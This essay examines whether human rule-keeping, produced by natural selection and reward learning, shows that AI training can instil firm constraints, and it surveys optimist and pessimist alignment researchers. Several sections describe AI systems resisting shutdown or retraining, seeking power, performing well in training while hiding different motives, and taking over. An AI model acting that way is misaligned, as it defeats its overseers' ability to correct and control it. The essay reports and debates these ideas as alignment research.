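# Human rule-keeping as evidence about AI: how evolution and learning produced people who keep moral rules at a cost

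## The question and the terms it needs

Many people keep some moral rules even when they would gain by breaking them and nobody would find out. Biologists and psychologists have long asked how such people come about, since the two processes that shape human beings, natural selection and learning from reward, both depend on results. A trait spreads if its bearers leave more offspring, and a habit grows stronger if it brings reward. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the same facts. Developers also train AI systems based on results, and they want those systems to keep certain rules without exception, so they may be able to learn from the human case whether such training can work.

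A well-known example comes from golf. In the first round of the 1925 U.S. Open, in Massachusetts, the amateur Bobby Jones was about to play from the rough at the eleventh hole when he saw his ball move slightly, which carried a one-stroke penalty. According to the host club, Worcester Country Club, he was alone and nobody else could have seen it. AP's *Hogan and Woods and other key anniversaries in the U.S. Open* (2025) recalls that officials could not confirm the movement and left the ruling to Jones. He gave himself the penalty and scored 77 for the round instead of 76. He finished the championship tied with Willie Macfarlane and lost the playoff by 148 to 147. If he had said nothing and the rest of his play had gone the same way, he would have won without a playoff.

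Jones supposedly told his admirers that they might as well praise a man for not robbing a bank, but the remark did not surface until 1960 and is quite likely apocryphal, according to Fried Egg Golf's *Bryson DeChambeau Could Have Been Bobby Jones. Instead he's Spaulding Smails* (2026). The same article quotes a 1925 newspaper report with a different explanation, that his conscience would have tortured him day and night had he kept quiet. A man who confesses to escape guilt gets something out of confessing, while a man who finds cheating as unthinkable as robbery may not be weighing anything at all. Confessing could also improve Jones's reputation, even though it put a title at risk. One anecdote is not enough to establish which of these moved him, and much of the research on human rule-keeping is an attempt to answer that question for people in general.

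### How selection and learning made people

Darwin argued in *The Origin of Species* that adaptations serve their owner and never exclusively the good of others. *The biology of cultural conflict* recounts that he later puzzled over people who give up their lives for a tribe, a nation or a religion. In *The Descent of Man*, he suggested that groups with many such people did better in competition with other groups.

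Few people try to have as many children as they can, even though evolution favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring. Learning raises a similar puzzle. People do not generally pursue reward itself, even though they learn by repeating whatever brought it. One might expect a lifetime of such learning to produce a creature that cares only about reward. But most parents would refuse a pill that made them feel certain their child was thriving while the child went hungry, although the pill would feel better than the truth.

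Selection and reward learning are both *outcome-graded processes*, meaning that they keep or strengthen whatever led to good results by some measure, regardless of the motive behind it. But they operate at different levels. Over many generations, selection made genetic variants more common if they helped their bearers or their bearers' relatives to reproduce. These changes accumulated to produce the learner, a brain with certain appetites, fears and social emotions and a large capacity to learn. Selection cannot correct a particular choice during a person's life, because it affects behaviour only through inherited traits.

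Learning then shapes the person. A child repeats what brings food, comfort or praise and stops doing what brings pain or a scolding, so the same child would develop different habits and loyalties in a different household. At most, Jones inherited a readiness to take rules seriously, and he learned the rules of golf through his upbringing.

People therefore continue to act on inherited traits even where those traits no longer help them reproduce. *Adaptation Executors*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with taste. If taste buds tracked reproductive success, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. This does not happen, because calories were the scarce item when human taste evolved and selection is too slow to have caught up.

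For the same reason, the question of why a trait spread is separate from the question of what its bearer wants. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises that of another organism. This definition doesn't mention motives, so it can apply to ants. In everyday speech, altruism means wanting to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober about how the two senses are related. If caring well for one's children gives an evolutionary advantage, parents who really care about their children will tend to leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to. The genes spread because of their effect on reproduction, but the parent wants her child to be well and may never have thought about her genes.

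Sober's argument also applies to rules. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has proposed that early human ancestors had some concern for one another, but that it was weak and often gave way to selfish drives. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* summarises, a capacity to make and follow norms, backed by guilt and resentment, made this concern more reliable, and individuals who had the capacity gained a reputation as good partners. If Kitcher is right, a sense of obligation spread because it helped people reproduce. Someone who feels obliged may still care about the rule for its own sake, and not for that benefit.

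An altruistic motive can also outlast its usefulness. Someone who sends money to hungry children in Darfur is helping strangers who will never repay her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* compares this to the taste for fatty food. When people had little friendly contact with outsiders, a general concern for whoever was nearby would mostly have benefited relatives and partners, and it may have been easier to evolve than a more selective concern. William FitzPatrick grants in the entry that such histories are largely speculative, because modeling how a motive could have evolved doesn't show that it did evolve that way.

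A competing view is that selection never favoured moral judgement as such. Humans may make moral judgements because they are intelligent and reflective, and the content of some rules may come from reasoning. A person who believes that there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000 usually believes it because she has followed a proof, and an evolutionary history of her belief would not explain why she holds it. Some moral beliefs may be like this. If so, the outcome-graded processes produced the intelligence that people used to work out part of morality for themselves, which would make the human case a less direct precedent for training rules into a machine.

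### Motives, constraints and sacred values

A person wants something *instrumentally* if she wants it only for what it brings, and *terminally* if she wants it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, which calls terminal desires "ultimate", gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street. She comes to want to go there, but only because she wants the espresso, so her desire to go is instrumental. A chain of instrumental desires has to begin with a desire that isn't instrumental, so some desires must be terminal. A terminal desire need not be either selfish or about other people's welfare, since a person might have a terminal desire to do her duty.

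The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose work the same entry discusses, think a terminal desire can come from reward. Reward learning is very old (sea slugs have it), and in their view it can instil desires as well as behaviours. They see a trace of egoism in concern for others that a person acquired because it brought her rewards, but they still count it as altruism. This matters for the comparison with AI because it means a history of reward does not by itself make a motive a mere means of getting reward.

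A *constraint* is a rule that an agent keeps even when breaking it would serve its other goals. This differs from a goal: someone whose goal is to reduce lying in the world might tell one lie to prevent five, while someone with a constraint against lying will not. A constraint also differs from a terminal motive, because the word describes what an agent does and leaves open why. A believer who never steals, purely because she fears hell, keeps a constraint for an instrumental reason. She may keep it as dependably as anyone while she has her faith, but she may stop if she loses it.

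Some constraints protect *sacred values*. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. An individual holds a value sacred when she refuses to trade it for money or other ordinary goods. Sacred values need not be religious. For example, many people refuse to sell their friendship or their vote. A *taboo trade-off* is a proposal to exchange something sacred for something ordinary, such as an offer to buy a child from its parents. People typically respond to such offers with outrage, and some feel that even considering one would taint them morally.

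People sometimes compromise on values they call absolute. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that many of them go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or as a tragic choice. Declaring a value sacred is therefore weaker evidence of a constraint than conduct like that of Jones, who accepted a loss to keep a rule.

### From people to AI

AI researchers care about constraints largely because of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that most goals give a capable agent reason to seek power, resources and its own survival. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to win at chess have different purposes, but each will fail if somebody switches it off, and each could do more with additional computers and money. A capable system could therefore come into conflict with people because they control things that would help it, even if it had no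 hostility towards them.

The argument assumes an agent that considers every available act and picks whichever best serves its goals. An agent with firm constraints leaves some acts out of consideration. An honest charity treasurer may badly want to feed more people and may know that money from another account would do it, but she does not treat embezzlement as an option. An AI system that treated deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown the same way might also not be drawn to seek power. But constraints only exclude the acts they cover. A rule against theft leaves many lawful ways to gain influence, and an agent that sees its own rules as obstacles may try to remove them.

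Developers train current AI language models in two main stages. In the first, a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, receives text written mostly by people and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions, a method called *gradient training*. Because the text is full of people arguing about right and wrong, keeping promises and breaking them, the network learns much about human morality. The second stage includes reinforcement learning. The model answers questions or carries out tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model trained to imitate people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software runs.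 Developers can write the grading standards to reward rule-keeping, but the grader scores what the model produces and cannot observe its motives directly.

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems behave as people would prefer. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain outside the social norms and institutions that restrain people. If so, an AI system's good behaviour would have to depend more on rules it keeps of its own accord than a person's does, because people usually have neighbours, employers and courts to reckon with as well.

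The inference from people to AI can now be set out in steps:

1. Natural selection and reward-driven learning are outcome-graded processes.
2. Together they produced human beings.
3. Some human beings keep some rules as constraints, and do so for the rules' own sake.
4. So outcome-graded processes can produce agents with constraints that they value terminally.
5. AI training is also an outcome-graded process, and it resembles the human processes in the respects that made the difference.
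6. So AI training can produce systems with constraints that they value terminally.
7. A system with suitable constraints of this kind would not seek power in the ways that the constraints rule out, even where power would serve its goals.
8. So AI training can produce capable systems that do not seek power in those ways.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Assessing that step requires knowing which features of human evolution and childhood produced the rule-keeping, because an outcome-graded process might lack those features. Step 3 is also disputable, since people who appear to keep a rule for its own sake may be protecting their reputation or avoiding guilt.

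Even if every step holds, the word "can" could refer to three claims of different strength, which are often confused. The *existence claim* is that outcome-graded processes can produce rule-keepers at all, and a single genuine case would establish it. The *reliability claim* is that these processes do so dependably. Testing it requires knowing how many people acquire the constraints and how often they keep them, so one honest golfer can't establish it. The *stability claim* is that the rules last as the agent gains ability and power. Humans provide little evidence for this, because no person has been able to rewrite her own brain at will and hardly anyone has lived without equals who could resist her. A developer who intends to let a powerful system act freely needs all three claims to be true of that system.

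Researchers who accept most of these facts about people draw different conclusions from them. Some take human rule-keepers as proof that training by results can instil constraints, and infer that developers can do the same with AI. Others expect AI training to miss its target much as evolution did, since natural selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures who want many other things. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that human rule-keeping depends on "approval reward", a proposed innate reward that people feel when those they admire approve of them, or when they imagine that approval. An AI system may well lack this reward.

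## The case that humans show constraints can be trained in

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope complained that their field spent too much time on imaginary agents and too little on people. They argued that humans were the only known general intelligences with values, and that many people plainly care about things other than their own reward. Whatever makes them care is physically real, so it must have an explanation. Turner and Pope wanted researchers to look for that explanation before building theories of ideal agents.

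### Values that form within one lifetime

Turner and Pope's main example was the old puzzle of how to write a program that wants real diamonds, and not just a high reading on its diamond sensor. Earlier work had approached this through AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, but they saw little reason to expect the answer there. They compared looking there to telling a friend who has lost her phone to search one exact map coordinate because it seemed promising. Some people do want real diamonds, so at least one process can produce a mind that does.

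They think the process works roughly as follows. Genes cannot encode a particular child's brother or dog, but they can build fairly crude reward circuits, such as one that responds to a certain carbohydrate. The child also acquires concepts of people and things by learning to predict what she will see and hear. A reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it, including some thoughts about her brother or the dog. Over time she comes to want the dog to be well, much as the parent who refuses the pill wants her child to be fed. Supporters admit that they can fill in only parts of this account.

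If they are right, the account supports the existence claim only for values. Caring about a dog is not a constraint, since the owner might still give the dog up for a good job abroad. The argument covers constraints only if people learn rules such as Jones's in the same way, and the diamond example does not show that they do. One critic compared the essay to an announcement that nuclear forces contain untapped energy, which is true but of little use until someone explains how to extract it. Supporters replied that hardly anyone had tried to learn from people in this way. They also pointed out that the principles that keep birds in the air apply to aircraft that can lift a ton, even though no bird can.

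Turner has also argued for something close to the stability claim. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, he imagines an AI system that comes to care about making bananas early in its training. As it grows more capable, it has a reason to steer its later training so that it keeps caring, because otherwise there would be fewer bananas. Turner says the argument isn't airtight. The same incentive would protect a bad value as well as a good one, and the argument applies better to goals than to constraints. A system that refuses to lie, but doesn't aim to reduce the number of lies in the world, may have no reason to resist later training that removes the refusal.

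### Evolution and reproduction

Turner and Pope draw little from natural selection, because they think AI training resembles a person's learning much more closely. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI alignment, accepts the comparison with evolution but thinks it supports optimism. The "sharp left turn" in the title of his 2023 essay, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities leap forward and its good behaviour fails to keep pace. Cannell thinks humans went through such a leap and kept reproducing. He estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful at copying their genes as a typical species of great ape.

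Many people have no children, but Cannell considers this irrelevant at the level of the species. Several overlapping motives lead people to reproduce, and some people deliberately set out to have many descendants, so their genes would spread if the other motives began to fail too often. He adds that archaeologists have found no remains of other species that built cities and then died out, as they should have if intelligence usually ruined reproduction.

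Commenters objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that make the population larger. If a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but each copy slightly lowers everyone's fertility, it will spread through the whole species even if the species then goes extinct. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, even though it would have made the population larger. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and between species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. His critics replied that anyone who picks an extreme result of a search and then calls it the target will never find a mismatch.

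The critics have the stronger arguments, but Cannell is right on a smaller point. The motives that lead people to reproduce have so far lasted through an enormous increase in human ability. This is some evidence for stability, though it shows a species succeeding rather than its members keeping a rule. Cannell expects each safeguard to fail in many individuals, perhaps in most. A species can survive those failures, but a single powerful AI system that stops following its rules could do lasting harm.

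The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller draws a more cautious lesson from the same history. Genes cannot perceive anything or react to events, yet they came to build brains that mostly produce behavior that helps the genes spread. Miller argues that genes do this by building the circuits that determine what an animal finds rewarding, and that the animal then learns how to behave from those rewards.

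Miller illustrates this with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and carnivores. Each creature had one neural network that controlled its actions and another that rated its situation as good or bad. Its genes fixed the second network for life, and the creature learned to act in ways that led to high ratings. In early generations the ratings were mostly terrible, so a creature could learn to run towards carnivores. Creatures with more sensible ratings survived to breed, and after many generations learning began to help.

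Engineers have already borrowed neural networks and reinforcement learning from animals. Miller proposes that they also borrow from the way evolution shaped brains to pass on genes, and copy the variety of animal motives. Animals have separate drives for feeding, mating, avoiding predators and caring for young, partly because reproductive success comes too late for an animal to learn from it; many invertebrates die before they see their offspring. Miller therefore doubts that any single measure of success could make an AI system safe, and he suggests splitting the problem into parts with different solutions.

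He therefore disagrees with Turner and Pope, whose approach he regards as a version of the blank slate, in which a few crude rewards produce everything in the human mind. The disagreement matters to anyone hoping to copy the human case. A developer might be able to supply crude rewards and ordinary experience if those are enough, but if human decency depends on dozens of specialised circuits, leaving out a few could produce a very different mind. One commenter on Miller's essay guessed, with low confidence, that a few thousand lines of code, a large but not hopeless amount to work out, could describe the human hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that holds much of the reward circuitry.

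Miller's comparison supports the existence claim in a broad sense, because it shows that learning brains can dependably serve an end they do not represent. It gives little reason to expect reliability, because the animals alive today descend from rare successes, and Miller counts quadrillions of failures behind them. The same commenter pointed out that evolution solves both easy and hard problems by trial and error, so the number of failures doesn't show how hard the problem would be for an engineer. That is fair, but the engineer would still need another way to find the right rewards.

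### Breeding as a closer comparison

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks the most important difference between human evolution and AI training is that developers choose what to reward, while nobody steered evolution. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he suggests animal breeding as a better analogy. If someone bred humans for friendliness and *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction from others, Christiano thinks they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of these friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

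Christiano's argument supports the reliability claim within the range that the breeders can test, and a limited form of the stability claim beyond it. Its support for the stability claim depends on gradual progress. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as the systems become more intelligent, so good behaviour would never have to survive a sudden leap in intelligence. Pope reaches a similarly hopeful view in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

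Breeders have done something like Christiano's experiment with dogs, though nobody has run it on people. According to *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. They also have a strong response to human faces in oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of those that do were bred for aggression. The essay adds that a superintelligent dog still might not be safe, because it might love having an owner and decide to replace humanity with better owners.

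Dogs also show the limits of choosing by behaviour. A breeder who keeps the gentlest puppies may be selecting for affection or for fear of punishment, which can look alike in everyday life. Similarly, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems above some level of ability would all perform well in training, even if their motives were very different, because doing well preserves their influence. Breeders would face the same difficulty with animals clever enough to understand the purpose of the breeding.

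### A small and uneven sample

Yudkowsky has called human evolution the only known case of its kind. One species is a small sample, and it is also biased by survival because, as Cannell concedes, a species that became too clever to reproduce would no longer exist to consider the question.

Turner replies that billions of children have started with reward circuitry and grown into adults who value particular things and do not simply pursue reward. Turner also thinks this process is closer to AI training than evolution is, since brains and artificial networks both change in small steps as they learn from prediction and reward. The number of children counters the objection that there are too few cases, but the cases are not independent. People share very similar reward circuitry, and other people raised nearly all of them. The cases are therefore good evidence about what human circuitry does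 under different upbringings, but much weaker evidence about an AI system built differently.

People also vary widely in how much they care about others, and some, including many people with psychopathy, care very little. Critics add that people tend to treat one another well partly because they have roughly equal power, and that people treat animals much worse. Supporters of Turner and Pope's approach point to devoted parents and to vegans, who care about creatures far weaker than themselves. They also find the variation encouraging, because picking the most caring person out of a thousand takes only about ten halvings of the group. If so little selection makes such a difference, they argue, whatever produces human kindness probably has room to produce more of it.

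This answer supports the existence claim but weakens the reliability claim, because a process that produces both deeply moral people and swindlers under ordinary conditions is not dependable, however good its best results are. Selecting the most caring person in the thousand would also require a way to recognise them. People already try to do this through interviews and elections, and they sometimes choose someone who is merely good at seeming to care.

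### Rules that a dangerous system could keep

The argument set out earlier assumes that a system with suitable constraints would be safe. Even if training did produce a system that kept its rules firmly, much would depend on which rules are suitable. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, William D'Alessandro examines systems that follow *deontology*, the family of moral theories that judge acts mainly by duties and prohibitions instead of by their results. He concludes that several respectable versions of deontology could lead a powerful system to threaten humanity while sincerely following its principles.

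One argument starts from the seemingly innocuous principle that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit. Since a child will feel both pain and pleasure, this principle forbids having one unless the expected pleasures greatly exceed the pains. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill make a related argument about everyday actions. Even a trip to the shops can affect when people conceive, and so who is born and what harms follow. Someone who takes the principle seriously and also thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it therefore seems obliged to do as little as possible.

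A system with such beliefs might switch itself off. Deontologists usually hold that a person may not kill one innocent person even to stop others from killing five. But some also think that people should act now to prevent their own future wrongs. A system that expected humans to use it to settle the galaxy, and so create vast numbers of new people, might decide to disable everyone alive today. A milder system might persuade people to stop having children, without ever using force.

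D'Alessandro argues that fixing this with an overriding rule such as "never kill people" is harder than it looks, because almost every act carries some small chance of causing a death. A rule against any such chance would forbid almost all action. A rule that allows risks below a fixed threshold needs an arbitrary cutoff, and it gives no guidance when every available act exceeds that cutoff, even if one would kill a thousand people and another would kill everybody. Weakening the principle about harm so that harms count only twice as much as benefits would avoid some of the dangerous conclusions, but the result begins to resemble a theory that judges acts by their consequences.

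D'Alessandro himself thinks the argument for doing nothing fails, and he does not claim that every set of moral rules is dangerous. A developer could also choose constraints on the basis of safety instead of taking them from a moral theory. For example, a rule against disabling the off switch implies nothing about whether people should have children. The problem about risk would remain, since many acts make a switch slightly more likely to fail.

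Human deontologists rarely cause this kind of trouble. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, argues that having children is wrong and that human extinction would be better sooner than later, but he has made his case in books and articles. D'Alessandro suggests that common sense, self-doubt, aversion to risk and social pressure keep people from acting on their more alarming principles, and that developers cannot count on an AI system to have the same restraints. If he is right, human rule-keepers are safe partly because of these restraints, and training that copied only their rules would leave the restraints out.

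## The case that human evolution is a warning

Pessimists about AI draw the opposite lesson from human evolution. For billions of years, natural selection has favoured whatever raised *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how many copies of its genes a creature passes on, directly and through relatives. Yet it produced people who use contraception and pay extra for calorie-free sweeteners. If such long and consistent selection for a simple measure didn't make people want to maximise it, pessimists argue, developers should not expect an AI system to want whatever they reward.

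### How training can miss its own measure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) puts this argument in technical terms. It calls something an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for one that scores well on some measure. Training is an optimizer because it searches for settings of a network's adjustable numbers that score well. The trained network may be an optimizer too, if it makes decisions by searching through possible plans. Programmers choose the measure that training uses, but nobody writes down the goal that guides the network's own search. Training keeps whatever goal led to good scores. In the comparison with evolution, selection corresponds to training and the human brain corresponds to the network.

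One of their examples is a system that learns to navigate mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. A system with the goal of reaching doors and one with the goal of reaching red things will therefore earn the same reward in training. But if the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, the second system will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

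Wanting a stand-in can also take less computation than wanting the real target. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe might slightly lower her chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Early humans also had no way to discover DNA from what they saw, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn model of genetics. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning seems to differ here, since a network's training data can contain information about what its developers want. They call the comparison with evolution merely "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

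### Abilities that outgrow their original purpose

Yudkowsky relies on the comparison much more heavily in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) He points out that human desires still served reproduction when people began to farm, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. They stopped doing so reliably only later, during a burst of new technology that included contraception. Someone watching only the first 40,000 years might have concluded that human desires reliably served reproduction.

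Yudkowsky argues that the world corrects false beliefs much more dependably than unwanted goals. A hunter who is wrong about where deer drink comes home hungry, and a network that makes a false prediction gets a worse score. But if an unwanted goal produces good results in every training case, nothing in training corrects it. In his view, this is why human reasoning extended from hunting to Moon landings, while human desires had no similar tendency to keep promoting fitness.

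### What people would refuse

Some readers rejected the premise, because most people want children and love the ones they have. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, replied in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) with a series of imaginary offers. One would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. In another, you would die now and something else would use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept both, but most people would find the second abhorrent.

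In the discussion under Soares's essay, Shoshannah Tekofsky objected that she knew people who planned their lives around the number and quality of their offspring. She thought humans were mediocre maximizers whose environment had changed too quickly. She expected birth control to favour people who want children regardless of their sex drive, so that desire and reproduction would realign within a few generations. Ben Pace answered that a woman who was truly maximizing would store her eggs and get other women to carry her children, perhaps thousands of them. Tekofsky thought the social backlash would make this a poor strategy.

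Pace's example is persuasive because people show so little interest in even modest versions of the plan. Tekofsky may be right about the longer run, but that would not help a developer much, because Yudkowsky expects that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI system will leave nobody to correct it.

Soares separates the claim that people don't maximize fitness from the claim that AI systems with similarly mismatched values would be dangerous. For the second claim, he argues that goals which overlap in ordinary conditions can require very different actions when an agent pursues one of them to an extreme. Parents would probably still love a child who somehow exchanged her biological body for a silicon one, although she would no longer carry their genes. Similarly, an AI system might value something that accompanied human welfare during training, and later find a way to get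 much more of it without benefiting anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought these arguments to a wider audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes how the book uses evolution as a cautionary tale for anyone who thinks that selecting for friendly responses will produce a friendly AI. The book's main example is food, according to SuperSummary's study guide of the same title. Selection for eating calorie-rich food gave people a taste for sugar, fat and salt, but even someone who knew exactly what selection had favoured would have had trouble predicting which foods people would choose. Bear fat with honey and salt has more calories than ice cream, but people often prefer the ice cream, and some deliberately choose the sweetener sucralose.

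A strange preference can be as harmless as a taste for ice cream, so the book also has to explain why an AI's strange preferences could lead to catastrophe. It argues that an AI with many different preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. If such an AI could easily take control of those resources, it would have a reason to do so.

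### Rules that nobody chose

The argument also applies to constraints. Jones kept a rule to his own disadvantage, but selection cannot have favoured a rule about moving golf balls. Other people refuse to eat pork, break an oath or sell a vote. Any of these people could establish the existence claim, because it does not matter which rule they keep. But a developer needs particular rules to take hold, such as rules against deceiving operators or resisting shutdown, and a system that firmly kept some unrelated rule instead would be no safer.

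Human rule-keepers are therefore an accidental success from the developer's point of view, and an accident doesn't show developers how to repeat it. Yudkowsky argues that developers have no general method for putting a particular property inside a system, or for checking that it is there. He agrees with Turner and Pope that people came to care at least partly about things in the world and not only about their own sensations. But he thinks this happened by chance, whereas they think it came from a process that researchers could learn to reproduce.

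Soares also calls it wishful thinking to hope that AI systems might acquire niceness, fairness and honesty as people did. Those who hope for this expect that a system surrounded by others who must decide whether to trust it will face the same pressures that made humans cooperative. Soares thinks this misunderstands where those human traits came from, but he leaves the argument for another occasion.

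The pessimists are right that finding some rule in a population is much easier than instilling a chosen one, but their argument applies better to natural selection than to upbringing. Other golfers chose the rules that Jones learned, and parents and religious communities also pass on particular prohibitions, often successfully. However, natural selection had already prepared children's brains to absorb norms, so this success would help a developer only if AI training prepared models in a similar way.

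### One fact and two conclusions

Both sides accept that evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who want other things. Turner goes further in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, where he describes human values as a failure of the brain's reward system to make people value reward itself. But he finds this encouraging, because he doesn't want an AI system that cares mainly about its own reward.

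The pessimists' conclusion also requires that at least one of the resulting goals be open-ended and strong enough to dominate the system's behaviour once it can act on that goal. Without this premise, an AI system with unintended goals might be as harmless as a person with odd hobbies. The premise does not follow from evolution's failure to make humans pursue genetic fitness, because a process can fail to instil a desire for what it selects for and still produce modest desires.

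Optimists point out that people don't maximize fitness, but they don't maximize anything else either. People have many desires, such as a taste for ice cream, that they can satisfy for a while, and they refuse some acts outright. Yudkowsky himself gave an evolutionary explanation for such ethical inhibitions in 2008. But the optimists' argument also depends on three claims that the human example doesn't establish: that AI training will produce a similar mixture, that the inhibitions will cover the dangerous acts, and that they will last as the system becomes more capable.

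Soares says he would refuse to be replaced by something that spread his genes, but would eagerly be replaced by something that used his atoms to pursue what he would want on full reflection. If capable agents tend to reach this view, a mixture of modest desires might be only a stage on the way to maximizing. But one person's answer can't show that they do, and many people would surely decline the second offer too.

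### Whether safe motives must be human-like

In an essay responding to the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems will have strange motives. He also accepts that a powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong goal without limit could leave a future with almost nothing of value to people. But he argues that developers need only a system that follows instructions and refuses to take power, which he considers less demanding than one whose goals are safe to pursue without limit. He wrote the essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, and speaks in it only for himself.

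Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between a constraint and a goal. An agent that simply refuses to lie has no reason to push the concept of honesty to an extreme. He imagines a system that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such a system might still refuse the lies that matter. Similarly, image classifiers can misclassify doctored pictures that would fool no human, yet still recognise an ordinary cat in a new photograph.

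On this view, a small error in a rule is usually less dangerous than a small error in an open-ended goal. Carlsmith says pessimists have argued that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster but have not made a comparable argument about slightly wrong rules. He also questions whether a system with one open-ended preference would attempt a takeover. It might want what power would bring but hold back because its inhibitions are stronger, it fears the consequences of failure, or it is satisfied enough with what it can get legitimately. Developers can strengthen the fear of failure by limiting the system's opportunities.

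Pessimists reply that a capable system will find a way around its rules, since each rule forbids only certain acts. Carlsmith considers this one of the most serious problems for his view, and thinks it would arise even if the system followed human moral rules exactly. Making the rules absolute would raise the problem about small risks that D'Alessandro describes, so Carlsmith prefers rules with great but finite weight, which a large enough gain could outweigh.

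Yudkowsky also thinks that accepting correction conflicts with general intelligence, since almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. He compares instilling such acceptance to training a system on arithmetic until it learns the general method, then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 as an exception. The system may apply the exception to familiar problems but not to new ones. MIRI researchers tried to find a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown, but they did not succeed.

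The arithmetic comparison is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that the world corrects beliefs but not goals. Believing a false sum would lead to failed predictions, whereas refusing to resist shutdown contradicts no fact. Pessimists could answer that the refusal would still make the system miss opportunities, so further training for results might gradually remove it. That is a reason to doubt that developers could preserve the rule, but it doesn't make the rule a mistake in reasoning.

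The remaining disagreement is largely about how much the dangerous situations will differ from training. In online material accompanying the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would constantly face unfamiliar situations because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid such a large change from training by increasing a system's abilities while it has no opportunity to seize power, training and testing it at the new level, and only then giving it more freedom. He mainly places his hopes in systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers find safer methods. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems smarter than people to refuse power when nobody understands their motives, and he wants those safer methods in place before anyone builds a full superintelligence.

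## The case that human rule-keeping depends on a special social reward

Steven Byrnes, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expects powerful AI systems to be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. But he thinks pessimists who expect capable agents to lie and grab power whenever it helps them need to explain why most people don't. He is dissatisfied with the usual answers, including the idea that people aren't clever enough and Turner and Pope's account of how values form. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he proposes that the human brain contains an unusual reward, approval reward, which future AI systems may lack. If he is right, people do learn to keep rules, but other rewards would not have been enough to teach them.

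### A reward for other people's feelings

Byrnes calls the brain's inborn reward circuitry its *reward function*. It marks pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and probably dozens of other things as good or bad. A reward in this sense is a signal inside the brain, such as the one set off when a hungry mouse eats cheese, rather than the cheese itself. As in Turner and Pope's account, desires are learned, but Byrnes stresses that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward.

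In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the social part of this system by whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and whether that someone is thinking about her. He uses "sympathy reward" for the pleasure of seeing a friend happy and the displeasure of seeing a friend suffer. Approval reward comes when the friend's feelings are about her or what she is doing. With enemies these reactions reverse, so their suffering is welcome and provoking them can be fun.

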